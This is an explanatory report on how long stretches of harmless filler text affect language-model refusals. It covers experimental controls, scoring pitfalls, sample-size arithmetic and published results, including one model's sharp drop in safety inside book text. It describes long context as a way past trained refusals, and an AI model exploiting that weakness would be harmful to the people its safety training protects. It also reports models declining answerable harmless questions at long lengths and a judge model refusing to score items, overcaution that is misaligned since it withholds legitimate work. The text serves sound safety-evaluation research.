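# How Harmless Filler Text in the Prompt Affects Language Model Refusals

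## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into someone's accounts. Researchers usually test this training by sending a model one harmful request on its own and recording whether it refuses. In ordinary use, a request often comes after other text, such as a long document, an old conversation or the record of hours of automated work, much of it unrelated to the request. Researchers have not yet settled whether this surrounding text, harmless in itself, changes how often models refuse, and the question is harder to test than it looks.

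Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to get into a partner's locked phone without the partner noticing. In one case, the person types only that request into a new chat. In the other, the person first pastes in a 200-page report on storm drains and types the same request below it. The report contains nothing about phones, relationships or security, and few people would think it entitles the person to a different answer. If the model refuses in the first case and helps in the second, it has responded to something besides the request, and it is difficult to find out what.

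Filler is harmless text that isn't needed to respond to the request. The drainage report is unrelated filler because it is about a different subject from the question. A manual for the phone's lock screen, which is also harmless but covers the same subject as the question, would be on-topic filler.

### Tokens and the context window

Language models read text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. This conversion is rough because the same passage produces different token counts in different models and languages, so "100,000 tokens" may represent different amounts of text in two experiments. At 500 words a page, the drainage report is 100,000 words long, or about 133,000 tokens, while the question about the phone is perhaps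 20 tokens.

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, and its context window is the limit on the context and the answer combined. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, likens the window to "working memory", as distinct from the larger body of text the model learned from. At every turn, a chat model receives the earlier messages and replies along with the latest message, plus any documents, images and results from software tools. It also receives the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. In a tutorial on memory, Anthropic points out that a good deal of text enters the context before the user's first word, including notes saved from earlier sessions. Even a question asked alone in a consumer app therefore has some text around it.

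Context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to a million in most of Anthropic's current models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the GPT-3 figure as the starting point of this growth. The drainage report is more than sixty times as long as GPT-3's window, but it fills only about an eighth of a million-token one.

### How training produces refusals

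A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse in a later stage, using example conversations and rewards for the answers they want. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older form of this training as teaching the model to either comply in full or refuse, based on the user's prompt.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes the main effect as a higher probability that the answer starts with a refusal word. On this account, a refusal is a prediction like any other and depends on everything in the context, so harmless text could affect it. The account probably fits older models best, because many recent ones produce long hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and the decision to refuse can form or change during that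 reasoning.

The examples used in training matter too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LongSafety* that earlier safety work had concentrated on short contexts and that other safety datasets were relatively short. They built their own dataset with an average length of 40,900 tokens. Their remark is two years old and concerns public datasets, so it may not hold for what the large companies now use in-house. But if safety training relies on short prompts, the habits a model learns from it may not carry over to long ones.

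Refusal has also become harder to define. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a different method called safe-completion training, which bases the reward on the model's answer. It penalises answers that break the company's policies, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise favours more helpful answers, which can include refusals that offer safe alternatives. Asked about the partner's phone, a model trained this way might withhold instructions and discuss trust or privacy law instead.

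Two measures are therefore necessary. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. The two may not add up to 100%, because some answers neither decline nor fulfil the request. For example, if a model ignores a question about getting into a phone and starts to summarise the drainage report, its refusal rate falls even though it has given no harmful help.

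Something other than the chat model can also block a request. OpenAI's post on its Astra model describes several layers of protection: the model's trained refusals, safety classifiers, and detection after the fact. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe. Filler could affect only the classifier or only the chat model, and a user who sees just an error message or a polite apology may be unable to tell which one blocked the request.

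### Attention

Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explained in a 2026 comparison of GPT and Claude models that in the traditional design each token attends to all the tokens before it. Some of these earlier tokens receive a large weight and contribute a lot to the next token, but most receive very little. The weights in the standard formula add up to a fixed total, so the weight on each filler token leaves less for the request.

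This crowding is called dilution. As filler is added, the request's share of the context, or of the model's attention, shrinks. The two shares can behave quite differently. The share of the context depends only on token counts. In the phone example, it drops from nearly everything, if the system prompt is short, to less than one part in 6,000. The share of attention depends on what the model has learned to look for, so 20 relevant tokens may keep a large weight among 133,000 irrelevant ones, but only measurement can show whether they do.

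Models also use different kinds of attention. The computation for full attention grows with the square of the input length, and Epoch AI lists several variants that require less. Sliding-window attention looks back only a fixed distance, while sparse attention can reach the whole context but does less computation over it. Some open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, use one full-attention layer for every three layers of a less computationally intensive kind. Only some layers might therefore have direct access to a request far back in the prompt, and a finding about filler in one model family may not transfer to another.

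### Why the question arises now

Hadeliya and colleagues observed in 2025 that safety evaluations had relied on short prompts and static tests of refusal. Developers still use short prompts as a main test but have added others. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports on single-message requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also covers longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the exchange towards harm. Because the added text in these conversations is part of that attempt, they don't show how the same number of harmless tokens would affect refusals.

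Contexts in real use have become very long, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 model calls from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work. At each call the agent sends back the accumulated history of the session, including the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their output. The median call carried about 119,000 tokens of history and only 875 new ones. More recent figures on the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, put the median history at about 141,000 tokens for Claude and 120,000 for Codex. For Claude, the longest one percent of calls carried more than roughly 920,000 tokens of history.

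So a routine step in these logs has about as much text before it as the drainage report. But the logs come from researchers who build computer systems, and long sessions supply most of the calls, so the median call is much longer than any in the first minutes of a typical session. An agent's history is also mostly relevant to its current job, and becomes unrelated filler only when somebody asks for something different. Agents also compress their history into a summary when it nears a limit. Codex does this by default before 272,000 tokens.

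The concern also entered public discussion on 26 August 2025, when OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on how ChatGPT responds to people in acute distress. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intent to die, but after many messages over a long period it may offer an answer that goes against the safeguards.

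OpenAI's admission deserves weight because it concerned the company's own product and a failure it said it was working to prevent. But it is weak evidence about filler. OpenAI gave no figures for the decline, and a long conversation about despair differs from a short one in much more than its token count. The subject keeps returning, the user's state may change, and each reply builds on the one before. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 raises a similar concern. Its reviewers noted that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company listed maintaining safety judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. This is also weak evidence about filler, because the simulated users were pressuring the model.

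### The token-count hypothesis and its rivals

One interpretation of such reports, the token-count hypothesis, is that the refusal rate falls because the context is longer, whatever the added text contains. If so, the rate should fall as filler adds tokens, provided the model, request and scoring stay the same. A refusal rate that rises with length contradicts this prediction. The hypothesis also predicts that two fillers of equal length will lower the rate equally, whether they consist of drainage engineering, a novel or last month's chats, so a large difference between them is evidence against it.

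The hypothesis names no mechanism. Dilution is an obvious candidate, but the hypothesis could be true for some other reason. There is also a weaker and more plausible version, in which length contributes part of the change and content the rest. A bare observation that models refuse less in long conversations cannot establish either version, because several other things tend to change along with the token count:

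- The added text can change the topic, and with it the meaning of the request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) treats some of this as desirable, since an ordinary-looking question may call for more caution after earlier signs of distress.
- Earlier turns can set a pattern of compliance, or something like a relationship between user and model. After forty helpful replies, a forty-first may simply be the likeliest continuation.
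- The request can end up further from the answer. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that attention may cope badly with very distant tokens because such gaps are uncommon in training.
- The model can lose ability in general. Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot".
- The tokens can be unlike anything in training, as with random strings or extremely long inputs. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training could trigger some of the refusals that appear under heavy padding.
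- The scoring can change, because a long or confused answer is harder to label as a refusal or as help. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in a separate work also titled *LongSafety*, built a test set of 500 cases to check how well automatic judges perform on long inputs.

Signs of distress earlier in a chat should make a model more careful, but a run of helpful replies may make it less careful. In a real conversation, these effects could cancel out, leaving the refusal rate unchanged even though both affected the model.

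The design of the phone example rules out some of the rival explanations. The report on drains is unrelated to the question, it arrives in a single message with no earlier replies, and the question comes last, just before the answer. Small changes would make those explanations possible again. If the person first asks for a summary of the report and gets one, the model has already complied once. If the person pastes the report below the question, 133,000 tokens separate the request from the reply.

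General loss of ability is the most awkward rival explanation, because length can itself cause it. If a long context makes a model worse at everything, including refusing, then the token count is the cause, but safety training has not failed in any special way, and better handling of long text might restore both refusals and general ability. The danger would also be smaller, because a model that stops refusing is much more useful to a wrongdoer if it can still carry out the task. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by putting the same filler around harmless tasks and checking whether the model still completes them.

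## How to separate length from everything else

Existing long and short prompts differ in more than length, so comparing them would not show what length does. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, used a language model to sort 4.2 million prompts and answers from OpenOrca, a public training dataset, by whether the answer delivered what the prompt asked for. Prompts whose answers failed to do so were about 44% longer on average. But these failures were most common among reading-comprehension tasks, whose prompts include a passage that sometimes lacks the answer. The type of task could therefore account for the whole difference in length.

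### The experiment and its controls

An experiment avoids this problem by changing the length and nothing else. The experimenter takes a fixed list of harmful requests and puts each one to the same model several times: once alone, and then below unrelated filler of, say, 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The question about the partner's phone would appear five times, four of them under a longer or shorter cut of the drainage report. The model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings stay the same throughout. If R(0) is the refusal rate without filler and R(L) is the rate with L tokens of filler, the length effect is

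R(0) − R(L)

A positive number means the model refuses less with filler. If the token-count hypothesis is right, the number should be positive and grow with L. Two lengths are too few to check this, because the refusal rate might hold steady up to some length and then drop, or fall and then rise again.

*Context Rot* (2025), by the database company Chroma, used the same plan to test ability. Chroma planted a sentence in a long text and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered. It kept the sentence and the question fixed while varying the length of the surrounding text and the sentence's position. The models did worse as the text grew, and since the question was no harder, Chroma could attribute the decline to the added text.

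A fall in refusals under the drainage report would still leave several explanations open, and each needs its own control.

**On-topic filler of equal length.** Comparing the drainage report with an equally long manual for the phone's lock screen tests whether the filler's subject matters. Chroma found that content affects models' ability. A single sentence on the same subject as the question, but with the wrong answer, lowered performance. Models also did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when the same amount of text was coherent.

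On-topic filler is hard to choose well. Hadeliya and colleagues used four types: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks. They noted that related text could give the model hints, and that for categories such as fraud or hate speech it could raise refusals by itself. So they added textbook passages close to the subject but not directly about it. Unrelated filler also needs to be checked for unsafe content. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of their screening classifiers marked unsafe. An experimenter should also use many different texts at each length, or the result may reflect what a particular text says rather than how long it is.

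To separate length from the position of the request, an experiment can place the same filler above the request in one version and below it in another, the two positions used in Lu and colleagues' *LongSafety* test. The version with the request at the end tests length more cleanly, because filler below the request also separates it from the answer. Chroma found no notable difference among 11 positions for its planted sentence, but finding a sentence is a different task from deciding whether to refuse.

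**Matched harmless requests.** Each harmful request is paired with a similarly worded harmless one, such as how to get into one's own phone after forgetting the code. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about biological research in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set frame the task the same way and differ only in their level of biological risk. *RefusalBench* uses these sets to compare models, but the same design would suit a study of filler.

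The experimenter then computes R(0) − R(L) for the harmless requests and compares it with the figure for the harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests both with and without filler, while its refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 40% when filler is added. The filler has made the model more reluctant in general, and the unchanged 90% may hide a decline in the refusals that respond to harm. If the general reluctance affects all requests equally and independently of their harmfulness, the refusals that respond to harm have dropped from about 90% to 83%.

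Simply subtracting the change in one refusal rate from the change in the other would be a mistake, because the rate for harmless requests usually starts near zero and has almost no room to fall. A model that has become less capable overall might refuse fewer harmful requests while still refusing 2% of harmless ones, so the experimenter also has to record how often it completes the harmless requests.

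### Counting three outcomes

The following invented figures show how far the refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate can diverge. An experimenter gives a model 100 harmful requests, first without filler and then with it, and sorts the answers into three groups.

| Outcome | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 90 | 70 |
| Model fulfils the request | 10 | 12 |
| Model answers off-task | 0 | 18 |

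Refusals fell by 20 points, but harmful compliance rose by only 2. In the other 18 cases the model gave an off-task answer. An experimenter who recorded only "refused" or "did not refuse" would report that failures had tripled, from 10 to 30. One who discarded the off-task answers as invalid would have 82 left, 85% of them refusals and 15% harmful compliance, and would report that refusals fell by only about 5 points. The model's answers are the same under all three ways of counting, so a study should publish the number of each kind.

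*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) sorts answers in a similar way, with a separate "failure" group for irrelevant or nonsensical replies. It also has a group for partial refusals, in which the model objects and then helps anyway. If the aim is to measure danger, the help should count for more than the objection.

The totals also don't show how the response to each request changed. The simplest reading of the table is that 2 requests went from refused to fulfilled and 18 from refused to off-task. The totals would be the same if the model had gone off-task on all 10 requests it used to fulfil and had begun to fulfil 12 that it used to refuse. The filler would then have led to 12 new harmful answers, six times the net increase. Only a record of each request under both conditions can distinguish these cases.

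### How many requests the experiment needs

Suppose that a model's true refusal rate is 95% without filler and 90% with it. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, which statisticians call 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no change. The number of requests needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the fall, 0.05, and V is the variance of the difference between two scores, one from each condition. If the two conditions use different requests, V is the sum of the separate variances, 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.1375. The experiment then needs about 430 requests per condition. With 100 per condition, the experimenter could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 points, from 95% to 83%.

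Using the same requests in both conditions reduces the number of requests needed. Models refuse some requests almost every time and others only occasionally, so two separate batches may differ in difficulty by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that comparing scores question by question removes this noise to the extent that the same questions are easy or hard in both conditions. In the formula, V shrinks as the correlation between the paired scores grows. The version of the formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives about 227 requests at a correlation of 0.5, and 149 at about 0.69, the highest correlation these two rates allow. The correlation reaches that limit when the filler removes 5 refusals per 100 requests and causes no new ones.

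In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired method reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The saving for filler tests is uncertain. One model's answers with and without filler may match more often than two different models' answers do, but long filler could also make its answers less consistent. With three of five common formulas and calculators, a user who adjusts for pairing in the obvious way gets about half the correct sample size, 515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example.

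In the invented table, the 20-point fall in refusals is much larger than noise would be likely to produce. Even without pairing, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points. The interval for the 2-point rise in harmful compliance runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 11, so the data could not show whether compliance rose. Detecting a true rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 requests per condition without pairing. Harmful compliance matters more for safety than the refusal rate does, but an experiment with a few hundred requests often can't detect small changes in it.

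Sending each request more than once also helps, since a model may refuse on one try and comply on the next. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third. More answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against the common shortcut of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time when it appears alone and 60% of the time with filler, it would probably refuse in both conditions at temperature zero, hiding a large change. If filler lowered the refusal rate for another request from 55% to 45%, temperature zero could make that small change look like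 a switch from always refusing to never refusing.

All these numbers assume that the requests are independent. Related questions carry less information, and Miller shows a case in which the true uncertainty was three times what the simple formula gave. The benchmark that Hadeliya and colleagues used has 176 entries, made up of four versions of each of 44 tasks. Shared filler creates the same problem, because a thousand requests that share one drainage report as filler still test the effect of only one report.

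### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

The harmless requests are necessary because models can refuse more as the context grows, even when no request is dangerous. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a very large rise in such refusals. The study examined both the number of instructions in a prompt and the length of the accompanying text. Its length experiment used the "Book of Veyra", an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures that a program generated from random tables. A model can't know these names and facts from training, so it has to find them in the prompt.

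Eliav cut the book to six nominal lengths between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens and presented each as markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), plain text, prose and tables. Tables came closest to the nominal lengths. Plain text with the same facts was about a quarter shorter, so its "128,000-token" version held about 94,000 tokens. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash at all six lengths, but tested Claude Haiku and two open Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, only up to 128,000 tokens because their context windows are smaller.

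At each length, Eliav asked 20 questions of each of three types, and asked each question three times in every format. Recall questions asked for a fact in the book, and absent-fact questions asked for one that was not in it. False-premise questions stated a wrong fact and asked the model to confirm it. For example, one gave a star's width as 500 thousand kilometres, when the correct figure in the book was 412 thousand. The model could correct the error, agree with it or decline to answer. The table shows how often, in percent, each model declined to answer the false-premise questions.

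| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

Every model declined more often at its longest prompt length than at its shortest, but the rate did not rise steadily. Sonnet 5's rate fell twice as prompts got longer, and Gemini Flash's fell between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. No model accepted the false fact more than 8.3% of the time in any combination of length and format. The models also never invented an answer to an absent-fact question in 5,760 attempts, though a model that declined everything would also get a perfect score on that test.

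Poor recall does not explain the early part of the rise. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every format, but Haiku declined 70.4% of the false-premise questions at 64,000 tokens. So Haiku could find facts when asked directly, but it usually would not correct someone who had stated one wrongly. At 128,000 tokens its recall also fell, to between 82% and 87% correct in three formats and 38% in plain text.

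Eliav describes the refusals of false-premise questions as "outright refusal to answer" and distinguishes them from both correcting the error and agreeing with it. A program scored the answers without a model judge, and Eliav has released the code, but the paper does not give the exact rule for counting an answer as a refusal. In another result, at 512,000 tokens, three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers to recall questions in markdown were literally "insufficient information". Many of the false-premise refusals are probably similar statements that the model can't answer, which have little in common with a refusal to help someone break into a phone.

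The study also doesn't isolate length. The filler is on-topic because it consists of more entries of the same kind, from 34 in the shortest version to 8,779 in the longest. Many entries share values such as a discoverer's name, which makes the right one harder to pick out. The same amount of unrelated text, such as text about storm drains, might have had a smaller effect.

Each length also had its own questions, so a few unusually hard ones could have shifted a result. To check, Eliav asked the same 20 questions from the shortest version at every other length, and refusals still rose with length. A study of harmful requests likewise needs to repeat the same requests at every length. In Eliav's test, however, the facts behind the questions stayed near the start of the book while more text followed them, so their relative position changed along with length.

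Eliav suggests two possible causes. Developers may have trained models to avoid confident mistakes, which would make declining the safer choice when a model is unsure, or the cause may be how attention works near the limit of the context window. Comparing a model before and after this training could distinguish the two, but Eliav did not run that test.

Chroma found refusals on even simpler material when it asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the time, typically from about 2,500 words onwards, sometimes with the same apology it might give to a dangerous request. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the time, once citing the risk of reproducing copyrighted text. Chroma dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter stopped it on 60.29% of these tasks. In another test, which asked questions about old chats, Claude Sonnet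 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing, although they were in the chat history of about 113,000 tokens.

A general reluctance like this would counteract any drop in refusals caused by weakened safety training. If Haiku received harmful requests inside the Book of Veyra, its refusal rate might stay high or rise, and we couldn't tell from that rate whether it still recognised the harm. Hadeliya and colleagues also saw an agent refuse some harmless tasks.

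### Errors in scoring

The simplest way to identify refusals is to search for set phrases such as "I cannot", but the accuracy of this method varies a great deal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of answers to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of which only sound dangerous. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a phrase list was nearly always right when it flagged a refusal but missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used patterns that agreed with people on 80.0% of 200 answers and counted too many refusals.

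Even an error that is the same at every length distorts the measured length effect. With a list that catches 56% of refusals, as in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the invented fall from 90 to 70 would appear as a fall from about 51 to 39. An error that changes with length is worse, because it can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a model declines equally often at every length, but under long filler it replaces its usual apology with a remark that the document doesn't cover the question. The phrase list would miss these replies, so refusals would appear to fall.

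Glass and Miron's results suggest that this could happen on a large scale. In their mostly harmless dataset, 81% of the answers flagged by a standard phrase list were ordinary helpful ones, and 94% of the answers that failed to provide what was asked contained none of the list's phrases. The list was designed for short replies to harmful requests, so this was a hard test for it. But many of the failures it missed were statements that a passage did not contain the answer, much like the replies that became common with Eliav's long prompts.

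Language models make better judges, though they are inconsistent. Glass and Miron ran one judge over the whole dataset five times, and 52% to 60% of the failures it flagged in any one pass got a different label in at least one other pass. They then gave a second model the same instructions and a sample of the failures that the first judge had labeled the same way in all five passes. The second model agreed on only 19.5%. The two models disagreed mainly on replies saying that the input didn't support an answer, which the second model usually counted as compliance. Two teams could therefore score the same long-context answers with the same written instructions and report opposite trends.

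Newer training methods also make refusals harder to detect. Hadeliya and colleagues first used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to detect refusals, but it missed many of GPT-5's because GPT-5 often declines by offering a harmless alternative. For GPT-5, they switched to a larger judge and explicitly instructed it to count these responses as refusals.

They also had their judges ignore the filler, and there is good reason to keep filler out of a judge's input entirely. The classifier WildGuard matched human refusal labels on 96.3% of the XSTest answers, better than phrase matching. But when Chen and colleagues tested it on unsafe text surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages, it detected 86% of cases at about 250 words and fewer than 0.1% at about 32,000, where almost 40% of its outputs were not usable labels. Detecting unsafe text is a different task from recognising a refusal, but a judge that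 handles long input poorly is a risk for both.

Long inputs may affect stronger judges less. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge that had to choose the better of two answers fell from 78.0% accuracy at 4,000 tokens to 44.4% at 64,000, though the second figure comes from only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% throughout. The simplest remedy is to show the judge only the request and the answer, which makes its input about equally long in every condition. Answers can still vary in length, and in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges did worse on longer answers in some datasets and better in others.

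A judge may also refuse to score some answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a test of a Portuguese-language model in which Claude, the judge, would not score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The average still appeared in the report, with no indication that it covered only four questions. In a paired experiment this would not necessarily bias the length effect, since the same questions would drop out of both conditions, but it could remove the most dangerous requests from the sample.

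People should therefore check a sample of the labels by hand. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one author labelled 100 answers without seeing the labels from two model judges. The answers were mostly of kinds where errors seemed likely. The two judges had agreed on 89 of them, and their label matched the human's on 81 of those. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. Studies of filler need a check like this at every prompt length, because a judge that is accurate on answers to short prompts may mislabel the vague and off-task replies that long prompts produce.

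## Unrelated documents around a harmful request

Several research teams have run experiments similar to the drainage-report one, giving models a harmful request along with unrelated documents. None used every control described above, and the results vary with the model, the instructions and the scoring. Three of the teams also compared unrelated filler with on-topic filler, and all three found that models were less safe with the on-topic text.

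### Equal amounts of different text

Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *LongSafety*. Their benchmark has 1,543 cases, each pairing a risky request with documents on the same subject. The documents average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens, about one eighteenth the length of the drainage report. They tested models from 2024.

In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues took 400 of the cases and gave four models the requests in four versions: with no context, with random words, with unrelated documents and with on-topic documents. The three kinds of added text were equally long. They then compared safety rates, meaning the share of cases in which the model behaves safely, whether by refusing or by giving a harmless answer. The safety rate can therefore stay the same while the refusal rate changes.

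On-topic documents led to the lowest safety rate in all four models, while random words and unrelated documents led to similar rates. This counts against the strict form of the token-count hypothesis, though length could still explain part of the change.

Random words and unrelated real documents gave similar results. Unlike a real article, a string of random words has no subject and resembles almost nothing in a model's training. Neither the strangeness of the text nor its meaning therefore seems to matter much when it has no bearing on the request, unless two opposite effects cancelled out. The two kinds of text could still differ somewhat in their effect, because with 400 cases, two safety rates near 50% can differ by about 7 points through chance alone, or somewhat less when the same requests appear in both conditions.

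The unrelated documents were not entirely neutral, because they came from cases about other safety topics. The question about the partner's phone might have come with articles about drug trafficking. Such articles could make a model more likely to refuse, which would make unrelated text look safer than it is. This effect was probably small, because random words, which had no harmful subject matter, produced about the same safety rate.

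A more serious problem is that many long-context tasks need their documents. Someone who asks a model to rewrite an article so that it insults a minority has to supply the article. If the experimenter replaces it with random words, the model has nothing to rewrite, and its answer may be harmless for that reason alone. Some of the difference between on-topic and unrelated text could therefore come from tasks that no longer made sense. A request that needs no document, like the one about the phone, would avoid this problem.

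### Two results that seem to be about length

Two other results in *LongSafety* do not isolate the effect of length. The more prominent is the gap between the models' safety on short requests and their safety on the full cases, where most of the 16 models scored below 55%. The documents in the full cases are on the same topic as the request, so the gap includes any effect of the topic. The scoring rule also widens the gap. Lu and colleagues ran every long case twice, once with the request before the documents and once with it after them, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. A request without documents has only one version, so it needed only one safe answer.

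Suppose a model behaves safely 70% of the time in each position. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both are safe is

0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

The model would then score 70% on the short requests and 49% on the long ones, even though the documents had no effect on any single answer. Real outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that refuses a blatant request in one position will usually refuse it in the other. If the two outcomes always matched, the score on the long requests would stay at 70%. In this example, the rule could therefore add 0 to 21 points to the apparent effect of length. Similarly, a published score of 55% could reflect a safety rate of 55% in each position if the outcomes always match, or 74% in each if they are independent.

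Lu and colleagues could have made the comparison fair by asking each short request twice and requiring two safe answers. Scoring the two positions separately would be even better, because it would also show whether the position of the request matters.

Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of context length. They sampled 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of documents, cut the documents into 100-word paragraphs and built contexts of several lengths from them. In the Llama 3.1 models, the safety rate fell continuously as the context grew.

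This experiment tests on-topic text, however, and it changes two things at once. The 500-word version contains the paragraphs most relevant to the keyword behind the request. Longer versions add less relevant paragraphs, which raises the total amount of relevant material but lowers its average relevance. The decline in the Llama models could come from the extra relevant material, the extra tokens or both. The two changes might have cancelled out in a model whose safety rate stayed level. Lu and colleagues suspect that relevance affects some of the models more than length does. An experimenter could test filler with the same cases by keeping the 500 most relevant words in every version and adding only unrelated text.

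### A stated request inside a book

A later experiment used newer models and much longer filler. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly found that models refuse far less often when they must infer a harmful aim from scattered information than when the aim is explicit. Their control condition, which used explicit requests, is close to a filler experiment.

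The control used the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests from 2023. Each model received every request three times: once with no background text, once inside about 16,000 tokens of text from books, and once inside about 64,000. The request appeared word for word at a random point in the book text. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which referred the model back to the request.

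With no background text, all 15 models scored 100% on safety. The average fell to 96% with 16,000 tokens of background text and 95% with 64,000. The table gives each model's score, in percent.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 99 | 100 |
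| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 | 99 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 55 |

Gemini 3 Flash produced 45 of the 82 unsafe answers at 64,000 tokens, more than the other 14 models together. Its decline from 100% to 72% and then 55% matches the token-count hypothesis. The decline is much too large to be chance, because with 100 requests the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is about 45% to 64%. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family, stayed at 96%. The effect can therefore be large, but it depends on the model, and a user can't infer it from the maker.

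The other 14 models averaged about 98% at 16,000 tokens and 97% at 64,000, so quadrupling the filler made almost no further difference. If each added token weakened refusal a little, their scores should have kept falling. The small initial drop may instead have come from the presence of a book. The closing question could then refer to something other than the request, and a model might treat the request as part of the novel or history around it.

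For most of these models, 100 requests are too few to distinguish a small effect from none. Because every model scored 100% without the book, all the changes were from safe to unsafe. A standard test for paired results needs at least six such changes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 64,000 tokens, only DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini Flash models had that many.

Fu and colleagues also ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests, which made smaller effects visible. None gave an unsafe answer without background text. With 64,000 tokens of it, gpt-oss-20b gave 4 unsafe answers, gpt-oss-120b gave 17 and MiniMax-M2 gave 19. MiniMax-M2 had a perfect score at that length on the first 100 requests, so its 100% in the table overstates how reliably it refuses harmful requests surrounded by filler. It gave more unsafe answers at 16,000 tokens (25) than at 64,000,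 so there was again no sign that longer text was worse.

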